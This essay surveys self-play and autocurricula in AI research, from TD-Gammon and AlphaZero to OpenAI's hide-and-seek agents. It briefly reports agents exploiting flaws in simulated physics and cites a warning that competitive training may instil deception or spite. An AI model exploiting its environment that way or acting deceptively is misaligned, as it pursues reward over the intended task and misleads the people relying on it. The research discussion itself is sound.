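# Autocurricula and strategic cycles: whether competition between learning agents keeps producing new capabilities

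## Self-play and the disagreement about where it leads

Self-play trains a computer program for a competitive task by having it play against current or earlier versions of itself. Researchers have used it since the 1950s, first for draughts and later for backgammon, chess, Go and several video games. It appeals to researchers because the opponent improves whenever the learner does, so nobody has to supply new problems or examples of good play. Some researchers expect self-play to keep producing new abilities for as long as it runs, while others expect that in many games it will cycle among strategies that defeat one another without getting better overall.

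### Agents, games and equilibria

An agent is anything that observes a situation and acts on it, such as a chess program that reads the board and moves a piece. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A policy may be fixed ("always play rock") or randomised ("play rock half the time and paper half the time"). In most recent game-playing programs, the policy is a neural network, in effect a large adjustable formula, that takes the position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move.

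Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an agent that receives an input, produces an action and gets back a single number that measures how good the action was. Training then adjusts the agent's policy towards actions that bring more reward. The reward often arrives late, so when a backgammon program loses after fifty moves, it is hard to determine which moves caused the loss. Supervised learning, the more common method when Tesauro wrote, avoids this difficulty but requires a teacher to provide the correct output for every input.

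A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum because if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the two players' scores always add up to zero. Two drivers choosing which side of the road to use are not in a zero-sum game, since both gain by making the same choice.

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. It is also the best response to someone who plays rock and paper equally often, because it wins half the time and ties the other half, while scissors breaks even and rock loses on balance.

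A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, and if one of them switches to another strategy, the average result stays at zero. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, describe the Nash equilibrium as the widely accepted notion of a solution for two-player zero-sum games. A player who follows the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors cannot lose on average, but gains nothing extra against an opponent who plays rock every time.

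### A ladder and a circle

The simplest form of self-play trains a new agent that beats the current one, replaces the current agent with the new one, and repeats. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a short algorithm. The results depend on the game, and two tiny examples show how much they can differ.

Suppose first that every player has a single skill number and the player with the higher number always wins. If each version of an agent beats the one before it, each must have a higher number than the last, so version 50 will beat version 1 even if the two have never played. In a game like this, an agent that learns to beat its previous version also gets better against everyone else.

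Now let the agent play rock-paper-scissors, with each version choosing the best response to the last version's move. It goes rock, paper, scissors, rock.

| Version | Skill on the ladder | Result against version 1 | Move in rock-paper-scissors | Result against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | rock | – |
| 2 | 2 | win | paper | win |
| 3 | 3 | win | scissors | loss |
| 4 | 4 | win | rock | draw |

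In both games, every new version beats the one before it. An observer who checked only those matches would see nothing but wins in both games, and could not tell that one agent has improved by three steps while the other has returned to its starting strategy.

The learner goes in circles because the game contains a strategic cycle, in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, and because the learner follows that cycle. An agent that settled on playing each move a third of the time would not go in circles, even though the game would still contain the cycle.

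### From backgammon to Go

Arthur Samuel used self-play in his 1959 draughts program, and Donald Michie used it in a 1961 noughts-and-crosses learner. Pollack and Blair (1998) recall in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that the field later largely abandoned the approach for a long time. Programs that taught themselves tended to develop eccentric, brittle strategies that looked clever but did badly against experts.

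In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. A neural network scored every legal move for whichever side was to play, and the program chose the move with the highest score. After each move, the training rule shifted the network's estimate of the result from earlier positions towards its estimate from the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network started with random weights, so the first games were aimless and could run to thousands of moves, compared with fifty or sixty in human games. Within a few thousand games, it had learned elementary tactics. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw position played at a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, which Tesauro had earlier trained on expert games.

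Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the versions that played champions, and the later versions also looked a move ahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 exhibition games in 1992, and version 2.1 then lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Self-play reached intermediate strength without built-in knowledge, but it matched the best players in the world only when combined with human expertise.

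Pollack and Blair suspected that much of the success of Tesauro's program came from backgammon itself. To test this, they replaced his learning rule with a cruder procedure. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and had it play a slightly altered copy of itself. Whenever the copy won, they moved the network's weights five per cent of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. To explain this, Pollack and Blair pointed to the dice, which carry play into positions that a self-taught program would otherwise never visit, and to the way the likely winner can change late in a game.

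They also found that their network learned quickly and then slowed down when it played a fixed weak opponent, and learned very slowly at first when it played a fixed strong one. It did better than in either case when it played the current champion, which kept the chance of winning near one half throughout. They expected more trouble in chess, which has no dice, because a program could play the same kinds of games over and over without ever exposing its weaknesses.

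The results that did most to quiet this worry came from the London company DeepMind. In March 2016, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). AlphaGo had begun by imitating human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature* in October 2017 by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples. A single network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead, and usually finds stronger moves than the network would pick alone. The program plays itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the results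 of the games. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for forty days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues remarked that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier literature had suggested.

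In December 2017, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It was also closer to the plain recipe, because it always generated games with the latest network. AlphaGo Zero had used the best version so far, which a new version replaced only after winning 55% of the games between them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained program won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo, and beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40. Self-play had now passed the strongest programs in three games without dice, despite Pollack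 and Blair's worry about such games.

### Arms races in biology

Biologists had thought about competitors that drive each other's improvement well before these programs existed. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave the idea its standard statement in their 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species*. An adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, changes the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, which may evolve a counter-adaptation. Where this happens in both directions, they argued, the result may be a runaway escalation, which they called an arms race.

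Under the life-dinner principle, the lineage under stronger selection may pull ahead in an arms race. Rabbits are under stronger selection than foxes because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses it only goes hungry. Arms races may also occur within one species, as when males compete with males. This symmetric kind most resembles self-play, where both sides draw on the same stock of strategies.

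Dawkins and Krebs thought an arms race could have outcomes other than endless escalation. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that keeps its rival from reaching one. Both may reach a mutual local optimum, as they thought flowers and bees had done. Or the race may have no stable end and "cycle continuously". Computer scientists who adopted the term "arms race" have mostly had escalation in mind.

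### Two expectations

On the first view, competition between learners never stops producing new problems. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate this with a one-player version of Go, in which the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The best plan is to put stones along the edge, and once a learner has found it there is nothing more to learn. A second player, whose stones get in the way, makes the game deep enough to have occupied people for thousands of years. Each player's improvement changes what the other has to solve, and Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. They write that self-play does seem able to keep generating innovations in very large games such as chess and Go. *An observation on self play*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes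 a passage that makes a stronger claim, that superintelligent agents of similar ability would always find one another challenging, so the "solution" to self-play is to grow more intelligent "without bound".

On the second view, a learner can win every training match without making progress. Balduzzi and colleagues hold that it is easy to run into games where self-play produces a series of agents that improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, with no gain in overall strength. They expect these strategic cycles especially in games where players move at the same time or hide information from each other, such as poker or the video game StarCraft. Pollack and Blair had earlier described the danger as a "cycle of mediocrity", in which a few champions beat each other in a ring and keep out all other players. The problem is not limited to badly designed learners. Gemp and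 colleagues report that a popular learning rule, which at each step favours whatever would have done best so far, cycles and fails to reach equilibrium in games with hidden information.

The two groups partly agree. Leibo and colleagues concede that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, an autocurriculum cycles through the same strategies, and Balduzzi and colleagues consider self-play well suited to games in which strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest. They disagree about which kind of game better describes the contests that matter, and about how much a better training method can help when strategies form cycles.

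### What forecasters have at stake

Large investments now depend on the answer. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The start-up raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. It aims to build superintelligence through trial-and-error learning in simulated environments. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel and self-taught systems to a renewable one that can go on learning "forever". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, describes the plan as applying the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing breakthroughs.

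If Silver is right, forecasters should worry less about the supply of human text and more about the supply of computing power. Abilities could pass the human level without slowing down there, as they did in chess within hours. If learners tend to cycle through the same strategies, the same computing power produces change without improvement, and a laboratory that measures each new agent against the previous one may take a long time to notice. If some domains show steady gains and others show cycling, forecasters would need to find out what separates the two before extending any trend line.

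AlphaZero also leaves open whether self-play produces broad ability. One algorithm mastered three games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and tested it only on that game. Anyone who predicts general ability from self-play therefore has to assume transfer, meaning better performance on tasks other than the one trained on, which those matches did not test.

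## The autocurriculum argument, premise by premise

The fullest case that competition will keep producing new abilities is a manifesto that Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes, Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel of DeepMind published in 2019. They argue that if intelligence is the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments, researchers who want more intelligent agents must keep supplying harder and more varied environments. Researchers had already built elaborate three-dimensional worlds in which agents learned to find their way through mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests from psychology, but building each one was slow, much like designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call the difficulty of supplying enough environments the "problem problem".

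Their lone Go player, who soon runs out of things to learn, represents every agent trained alone. An agent in a maze, for example, can become only as clever as the maze requires. They argue that life on Earth avoided this problem because each species is part of other species' environment. For example, early photosynthesising organisms put oxygen into the atmosphere, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it.

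### How a rival's change becomes something to learn

In the manifesto, a challenge is a change in the environment that alters how well one policy does compared with others. It may be unwelcome, as when prey evolve a defence against a predator's usual method of hunting. Or it may be an opportunity, as when animals reach an uninhabited island where ways of foraging that failed on the crowded mainland work.

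A reinforcement learning agent must choose between exploiting, which means doing what has worked best so far, and exploring, which means trying something else in the hope of finding better. If it only exploits, it soon stops seeing anything new unless its environment changes. Challenges matter because they change the environment so that the agent's old policy stops working well, and the agent then meets new situations without seeking them. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

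They also separate choosing a strategy from learning to carry it out. In rock-paper-scissors, carrying out the strategy is trivial. In a simulated wrestling match, an agent may do best to dodge a charge, but it must still learn which joints to move and when. Suppose two ways of moving each win half the games against the current opponent, so the learner gains nothing by favoring either. The opponent then changes its strategy, and the first way now wins 70% of games while the second wins 20%. The learner can now improve by favoring the first, and in doing so it may discover movements it would never have tried against the old opponent. A rival's change of strategy can therefore free a learner from a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better.

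### Rivals outside and free-riders inside

An exogenous challenge comes from a competitor at the same level, such as another player or another species. The arms races that Dawkins and Krebs described and the contests in self-play both consist of such challenges.

An endogenous challenge comes from within a group whose members fail to coordinate or start competing with one another. One of the manifesto's examples is cancer, in which cells that normally cooperate begin to multiply at the body's expense. Human societies face a similar problem in social dilemmas, where each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do so. If a village shares a fishery, a fisherman who holds back gives up his own catch and hardly helps the stock, so everyone keeps fishing until the stock collapses.

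The village can escape by creating an institution, meaning a system of rules, norms or beliefs that changes what people gain from their choices. For example, the village might punish anyone who takes too many fish. But somebody has to do the punishing, and each villager would rather leave it to the others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. If the village hires watchmen, it has to make sure they do their job. Leibo and colleagues conclude that social dilemmas have a "no-free lunch" property, meaning that resolving one creates another elsewhere. They suggest that the resulting series of problems may grow steadily in scope and complexity.

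Competition between groups can also reduce conflict within them. Ant colonies whose workers cooperate well tend to beat colonies whose workers do not, which favours arrangements that limit conflict inside the colony.

### The argument in six steps

Leibo and colleagues do not number their premises, but the hope that competition will produce ever more general ability needs all six of these:

1. A learner's environment limits what it can learn.
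2. Other learners change that environment as they adapt.
3. The problems they create are of suitable difficulty.
4. The problems are new.
5. Learners keep the skills they acquire.
6. Those skills carry over to other tasks.

The manifesto makes its most confident claims about the limits of a lone learner and the effect of adapting rivals. It presents suitable difficulty mainly as a benefit of self-play and expresses open doubt that the problems will always be new. It discusses whether skills carry over the least.

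### A learner's environment limits what it can learn

The best objection comes from recent work in which a single learner makes better use of the problems it has, or makes new ones out of them. Some of this work also uses the word "autocurriculum", but for training in which no rival adapts to the learner. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model using its own performance to decide which problems to train on.

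The method starts with a fixed collection of problems, a teacher that can demonstrate solutions, and a verifier that checks whether a final answer is correct. In each round, the verifier identifies problems that the current set of models gets wrong. The teacher demonstrates solutions only to those, and a new model learns from the demonstrations and joins the set. Let *d* measure the complexity of the class of models and ε the error rate the user accepts. Ordinary training needs a number of demonstrations roughly proportional to *d*/ε, while the new method needs roughly *d*, leaving out slowly growing factors. Cutting the accepted error rate from 10% to 1% therefore requires about ten times as many demonstrations in ordinary training, but hardly changes the number the new method needs.

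This makes learning much more efficient but doesn't remove the limit. The proof assumes that some model in the class answers every problem correctly. A learner that finds such a model has no mistakes left to train on, which puts it in the same position as the lone Go player.

A sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), goes further by letting the learner design sub-problems. The task is to predict the final result of a long computation that applies the same unknown rule at every step. The learner cuts the computation into short pieces, learns those, and joins them to solve longer ones. This can work even if the starting model has a reasonable chance of solving only the short pieces and would almost never complete the whole computation. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) describes a related method that turns a language model's unfinished attempts into new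 starting points for practice. Even training that began from a single task could produce a model that improved its answers over repeated attempts on tasks not used in training.

A lone learner can therefore get well past its starting ability, which weakens any claim that it needs rivals to improve. But the sequel's method still relies on people to supply the long task and a way to check the answer, and it works because every step of the computation follows the same rule. Leibo, with Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, had already answered a similar objection in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). They granted that rewarding curiosity, or letting agents set their own goals, can help a lone agent explore, but replied that the designer must still decide which direction it should explore in.

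### Other learners change the environment as they adapt

Artificial rivals could apply this pressure much faster than natural ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that training can change software far faster than natural selection changes animals, and that interaction with other adapting agents could strengthen selection further.

But having other agents around is not enough. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) gives the example of ants, which live in a rich social environment that does not constantly change. Human social life keeps changing because people invent tools and ideas and pass them on. Learners may also stop changing once they reach an equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues themselves expect competitors to approach a Nash equilibrium in games with few strategies. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that learning in much multi-agent research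 typically settles into a static or cyclic equilibrium.

The manifesto's answer is to make success itself disturb the equilibrium. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), several "species" of agents live on simulated islands, and all members of a species share one neural network. When a species earns more reward on an island, the program tends to send more members of that species there in later rounds. The total number of agents stays fixed, but a successful policy crowds its own island, which may stop it from working.

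They tested the idea in a game called Clamity. Each agent begins as a swimming larva and can settle at any moment, after which it grows a shell and can no longer move. A settled clam gets a steady reward for filtering food, which encourages agents to settle on the first step. Richer feeding spots lie more than ten steps away, but an agent cannot see them from the start, and it forgoes some reward with each step it spends swimming. Agents trained alone never discovered these spots. Clams whose shells touch filter no food, so settling early becomes less rewarding as the population grows. This pressure led agents trained in a crowd to swim farther and find the richer spots.

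Clamity shows that rivals can help a learner escape a poor solution, but not that they will keep changing the problem forever. The game has a best solution, which is to swim quickly to a rich spot and settle there. In a footnote, *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* also concedes that populations may oscillate endlessly instead of growing, and that strategies in self-play may also oscillate endlessly.

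### The problems are of suitable difficulty

Self-play keeps opponents roughly equal, which helped Pollack and Blair's backgammon network learn. Gemp and colleagues define an autocurriculum as a curriculum that automatically fits the learner's skill level.

An equal opponent may still have nothing to teach, as when both players of rock-paper-scissors are already at equilibrium. Nor does a lopsided score always mean that a task is too hard, as Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, illustrate with a team game based on StarCraft. In one case, the agents gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to a single remaining enemy. Their win rate was 0%, yet they were close to a winning strategy. A separate model that watched recordings of the games chose to keep training them on the same task, and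 their win rate rose to about 80%. (Here "autocurriculum" has a looser meaning again, since an outside model picks the tasks.)

This premise is harder to defend for endogenous challenges, because one agent often cannot solve them alone. In the fishery, a useful solution requires many people to change at once, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that chance discovery becomes exponentially less likely when several agents must explore together. They saw hints of a solution in an experiment on shared resources, where some agents learned to punish others for taking too much. In simple models of economic competition, however, Gemp and colleagues found that independent learners failed to discover alliances that would have benefited them. The agents formed alliances only after researchers gave them a way to make contracts. The manifesto's argument depends on agents creating institutions themselves,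 but in this case the researchers supplied the institution.

### The problems are new

The most important point here is Leibo and colleagues' concession that a learner in a game like rock-paper-scissors faces the same underlying challenges again, though it may carry out its strategies a little differently on each round.

Leibo and colleagues are more hopeful about chess and Go. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences of human experts, and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations. They presume that the dropped sequences had proved inferior. In later work, Duéñez-Guzmán, Leibo and colleagues are more pessimistic about such games. Citing research on how strategic cycles change with skill, they conclude that two-player zero-sum contests eventually leave skilled players with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. They think continuing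 innovation may be possible only outside such contests, where agents can also cooperate, form relationships and learn from each other.

That strengthens the claim that solving one social dilemma creates another. Researchers have proposed several ways to stop the regress. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes one in which everyone pays into a central fund for punishment before the game begins. The group can then identify those who refuse to contribute, even if nobody has broken a rule. A society might also let punishers take resources from the offender or gain a reputation that makes others want to work with them.

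The manifesto responds that proposals of this kind overlook several difficulties. Punishment is easy only if monitoring is easy, which is true of some uses of farmland but often not of other shared resources. Coordinating many punishers takes effort, and communities put substantial resources into making punishment legitimate. Where reputation matters, cheats can try to inflate their own.

These replies make it plausible that an institution that solves one dilemma always creates another, but they do not establish that each new dilemma differs from the last, which the premise also requires. Punishing people who fail to punish, and then punishing those who fail to punish them, looks much like one problem repeated at higher levels. Faking a reputation is a better example of a new problem, because it takes different skills from overfishing. Leibo and colleagues leave open whether anyone can state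 the no-free-lunch claim formally and what experiment could refute it.

### Learners keep the skills they acquire

If a learner forgets how to beat an old strategy, that strategy can return, and the learner may have to rediscover the same answer. Leibo and colleagues accept that this can make an autocurriculum cycle through old strategies. They say that successful self-play programs in practice train against many earlier policies as well as the latest one.

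For the history of life, they have to explain more. Arms races and conflicts within groups occur throughout the animal kingdom, yet only humans have built up technology on anything like our scale. Leibo and colleagues credit the exceptionally long cultural memory of humans, which they think lets people avoid cycles and add one innovation to another. They describe two feedback loops that could act as a ratchet, holding each gain in place while people look for the next:

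- **Cumulative culture.** A growing population competes harder for resources, which encourages invention. People copy inventions that help them survive, and the population grows again. A larger population is also less likely to lose a technique through an accident such as the death of its only master. The loop may run until the environment can support no more people.
- **Self-domestication.** A growing population gives aggressive individuals and free-riders more opportunities. Groups punish aggression, sometimes by death, and over many generations people become more tolerant of those outside their family. Tolerance may have helped communication and eventually language to develop. Better communication in turn makes it easier to coordinate punishment and track reputations, so institutions can accumulate.

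The claim that long memory sets humans apart is open to dispute. *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in artificial navigators who are social and memory-guided* (2022) notes that cumulative culture also occurs in other species, and reports a simulation that produced a simple form of it without language or advanced thought. The agents headed for a goal, stayed near one another and remembered routes imprecisely. Newcomers who travelled with experienced partners followed established routes, and routes improved over successive generations. Removing either the memory or the tendency to stay close weakened the improvement. The improvement was also limited, because a route to a fixed goal can be shortened only so far. If such a simple mechanism can preserve gains, programmers may find a ratchet easy to build, but something else must explain why human culture went so much further.

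Memory also supports the argument less than the manifesto suggests. In rock-paper-scissors, remembering every past opponent may lead a player to the equilibrium, which ends the cycling without producing anything new to learn. The ratchet therefore supports the claim that learners keep their skills, but something else must supply new problems.

Machines can already copy one another in limited ways. Gemp and colleagues describe agents that watched an expert find its way through a simulated world and later recalled what they had seen, even on tasks absent from their training. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues object that such copying cannot produce continuing innovation by itself, because someone must first demonstrate the behaviour. In 2024 they judged that multi-agent methods still failed to make innovations build on one another. They expected a system to do better if it combined competition with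 social relationships, language and cumulative culture.

### The skills carry over to other tasks

This premise is essential under the manifesto's definition of intelligence, because an agent that gets better only at beating its rivals has not adapted to a diverse set of environments. The evidence comes mostly from human history. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* cites the spread of human foragers from Africa into nearly every climate on Earth by about 14,500 years ago, driven partly by population growth. People learned to find water in the Australian desert and to hunt seals beneath Arctic ice. But in the experiments, every island had the same environment, so agents that moved between islands never had to adapt to a new habitat.

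Some autocurricula create harder environments by altering ones that learners have already mastered. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that these produce a series of increasingly complex behaviours, but not a small set of basic skills, with rules for combining them, from which a learner could build solutions to many other problems. Competition between agents may have the same limitation, since a defence shaped around one opponent's habits may be useless elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues define an innovation as a new, robust and repeatable ability to solve problems, and experiments are needed to show whether competition produces such abilities.

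*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that training agents to outdo one another could also favour aggression, deception or spite, as evolution may have done in humans. These dispositions can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal, so an agent trained to win a contest might also show them in work that calls for cooperation.

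## What hide-and-seek and similar experiments showed

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek and went through six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. The agents learned to use tools without any reward for touching them. Two earlier experiments had shown that competition could teach physical skills, but only with help from the researchers.

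### Wrestling and Capture the Flag

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained agents with four-legged and humanoid bodies in four simulated contests, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. The winner of a sumo match gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. The wrestlers learned to brace themselves, to charge, and to sidestep a charge at the edge of the ring, although none of these moves earned a reward of its own.

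Competition alone was not enough for the agents to start learning, because an agent that cannot stand almost never wins by accident. For roughly the first 10–15% of training, the researchers therefore also rewarded basics such as standing up and moving towards a goal. They found these extra rewards crucial at the beginning but harmful if they continued. Wrestlers that received them throughout training learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and they lost to wrestlers whose extra rewards had faded out.

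Results also depended on which versions of an opponent an agent trained against. Humanoid wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways, compared with 63% for those that trained against versions from the more recent half of training. After very long training, agents also specialized in beating one particular opponent, and their win rates oscillated as the two adapted to each other.

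Bansal and colleagues tested whether skills learned in sumo wrestling transferred to a new task by exposing a simulated humanoid trained in sumo to wind. Under the weakest wind, it stayed up for 372 time steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained alone to walk. However, the walker had never practised standing firm, so an agent trained alone to resist random shoves would have been a fairer comparison.

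In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams raid each other's bases. After about 450,000 games on randomly generated maps, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players on maps new to both. Two professional games testers who practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents still won only a quarter of their games. The agents reacted faster at close range and aimed better than people, but they kept their lead when the researchers reduced their aim to a human level.

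A simpler self-play agent did much worse. It levelled off below strong human players when given hand-tuned rewards for useful events, and it learned nothing when trained only on wins and losses. The successful agents had varied partners and opponents, a network with better memory, and a procedure that evolved each agent's rewards, so competition was only one source of their skill. They also lost some behaviours they had learned, such as following a teammate who carried the flag, which became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.

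### The game and its six phases

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents without a population of policies or rewards for intermediate steps in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated area with movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly generated walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

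After that, the hiders received +1 at every time step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area.

Baker and colleagues trained a single neural network to control all the agents, using self-play and a standard method called proximal policy optimisation. This method makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. During training the critic received information about the whole area, while each agent acted only on its own observations.

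| Phase | What the agents learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | at the start |
| 2. Shelters | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | after about 25 million games |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | about 75 million games later |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | about 10 million games later |
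| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | after about 380 million games in total |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before building | in response to surfing |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. Box surfing was possible because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent could stand on a box, grip it and move it across the floor. Agents also exploited other flaws in the simulated physics.

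The hiders kept earlier strategies as they learned new ones. In the last phase, surf defence, they locked the ramps and the spare boxes and still built a shelter, which looks more like progress than a cycle. But Baker and colleagues identified the phases by tracking how agents moved and locked objects, and did not report matches between late and early agents. Rewards don't show whether the hiders improved either, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

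### What the phases depended on

Progress required a great deal of computation. The standard set-up reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours, using batches of 64,000 short stretches of play per network update. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of games needed, but training with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. A laboratory with less computing power might have concluded that the game leads to fewer new strategies than it does. Training also stalled at ramp use, given the same amount of computation, when the critic received only the agents' observations.

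The layout of the world affected the number of phases just as much. With one hider, one seeker, seven boxes of fixed shape and random walls, all six phases appeared. When the researchers removed the walls and changed nothing else, only two appeared, and hiders carried boxes around as shields. Larger teams and more varied boxes raised the number to four, still without walls. The rules and rewards were the same in every case, so competition alone cannot explain why the number of phases differed.

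Hiders used the same tools differently when the rules changed. In one variant, they had to protect food scattered across the area. During the preparation time, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

Competition gave the hide-and-seek agents a reason to move boxes, because doing so could help them beat the other team. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes a lot when the researchers counted only new box positions, but far less when they counted anything new an agent could observe, presumably because almost everything the agents did then counted as new. The hide-and-seek agents learned to move boxes without the researchers having to choose what they should explore.

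This supports the claim in Leibo and colleagues' manifesto that a rival's adaptation can guide exploration. It gives much weaker support to the hope that the process never ends. Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play in sufficiently complex worlds could lead to open-ended growth in complexity, but they acknowledge that the possible strategies in their own world are limited and will probably not go beyond the six phases. If richer worlds only allow more phases before progress stops, someone still has to build each world, which is the "problem problem" again.

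### Whether the skills carried over

The researchers also tested whether what the network learned in hide-and-seek helped with other tasks. They reset its final layers and trained it further on four new tasks. For a fifth task, counting objects, they left the network unchanged and trained only a small addition that read its memory. They compared the hide-and-seek network with one that started from random weights and one trained to seek novelty.

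| Task | What the agent has to do | Result after hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | slightly better than both comparisons |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover | slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Predict how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | slightly worse than novelty-seeking |
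| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as random weights, reached slightly more slowly |

The margins were small, and most results were averages of only three training runs. Shelter construction was the most surprising failure, because the agents had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games yet learned the task no faster than a network with no prior training.

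Baker and colleagues think the network's skills were entangled with the particular situations of hide-and-seek, so further training could not easily extract and reuse them. They suspect that on the three tasks where the network did better, it reused its ways of representing the scene rather than the skills themselves. They hope that agents that must use a skill in many different settings will learn it in a more general form.

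A further test compared networks from each of the six phases. On lock and return, scores rose with every phase, and the network from the last phase did 20% better than the one from the first. On object counting, the phase-one network did extremely well, but later ones lost the ability. On the two building tasks, networks from all phases did about equally well, including one from before any tool use. Continued competition therefore seems to have improved memory and navigation, but the agents' increasingly clever use of boxes and ramps does not seem to have transferred beyond hide-and-seek.

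### When one side does not learn

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) describes a more recent experiment, using a game in which an attacker spends energy on enemy units and chooses each unit's lane, health, speed and other traits. The units then advance by fixed rules towards four defenders, who try to survive as long as possible by moving sideways, shooting and healing. Hill trained both sides on a laptop for only 500 games, repeated this 100 times, and counted the games in which each of four tactics appeared.

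| Tactic | Both sides learn | Opponent acts at random | Both act at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanking: attacker sends units down both edges | 94.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Tandem: attacker sends one unit behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| Spreading: defenders occupy different lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Focusing: defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |

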